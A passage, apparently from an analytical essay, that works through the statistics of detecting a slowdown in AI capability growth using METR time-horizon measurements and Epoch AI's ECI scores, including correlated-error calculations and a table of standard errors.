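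The four measurements are unlikely to be independent, because METR tests its models on the same tasks. If METR's recorded human time for a hard task is too long, every model that completes the task scores too high. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. A fall from 14.5 to 8 hours is 0.59 in natural logarithms, so one task could cancel a year of divergence between the forecasts.

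If the errors in any two measurements have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their average is

s · √((1 + (n − 1) · ρ) / n)

The table shows the effect of a correlation of 0.5. It also includes the ECI. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If that is a 90% interval and 5 points equal one doubling of the horizon, the standard error is about 0.29.

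| Measurement | Standard error | Years until the gap is two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| One time horizon | 0.66 | 2.2 |
| Four time horizons, independent errors | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| Four time horizons, correlation of 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited time horizons, correlation of 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| One ECI score | 0.29 | 1.0 |

When errors are correlated across models, testing more models on the same tasks soon stops helping, and adding new tasks helps more. Errors common to all models don't affect the estimated growth rate, but errors on the hardest tasks do, because only the newest models reach those tasks. *My picture of the present in AI* notes that METR's older task set can no longer measure most 50% horizons at the frontier. A test that starts now needs harder tasks, and METR would also have to run models from before the change in growth on the new set.

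Smaller differences take much longer to detect. With a single time horizon measurement, it would take more than five years after the same slowdown to tell an elasticity of 0.86 from one of 0.50. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would take even longer, about seven and a half years with one model from each company, because at an elasticity of 0.86 their horizons should diverge by only 0.25 a year, and both measurements contain errors.

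Retraining avoids the wait because researchers can choose a large difference in compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.454, which implies that two models trained on the same recipe with a hundredfold difference in compute should differ by 2.1 in log horizon. The standard error of that difference would be 0.93 even if both measurements were as noisy as the one for Opus 4.6. Researchers could therefore detect the effect of training compute from one pair of models as soon as METR had tested them.
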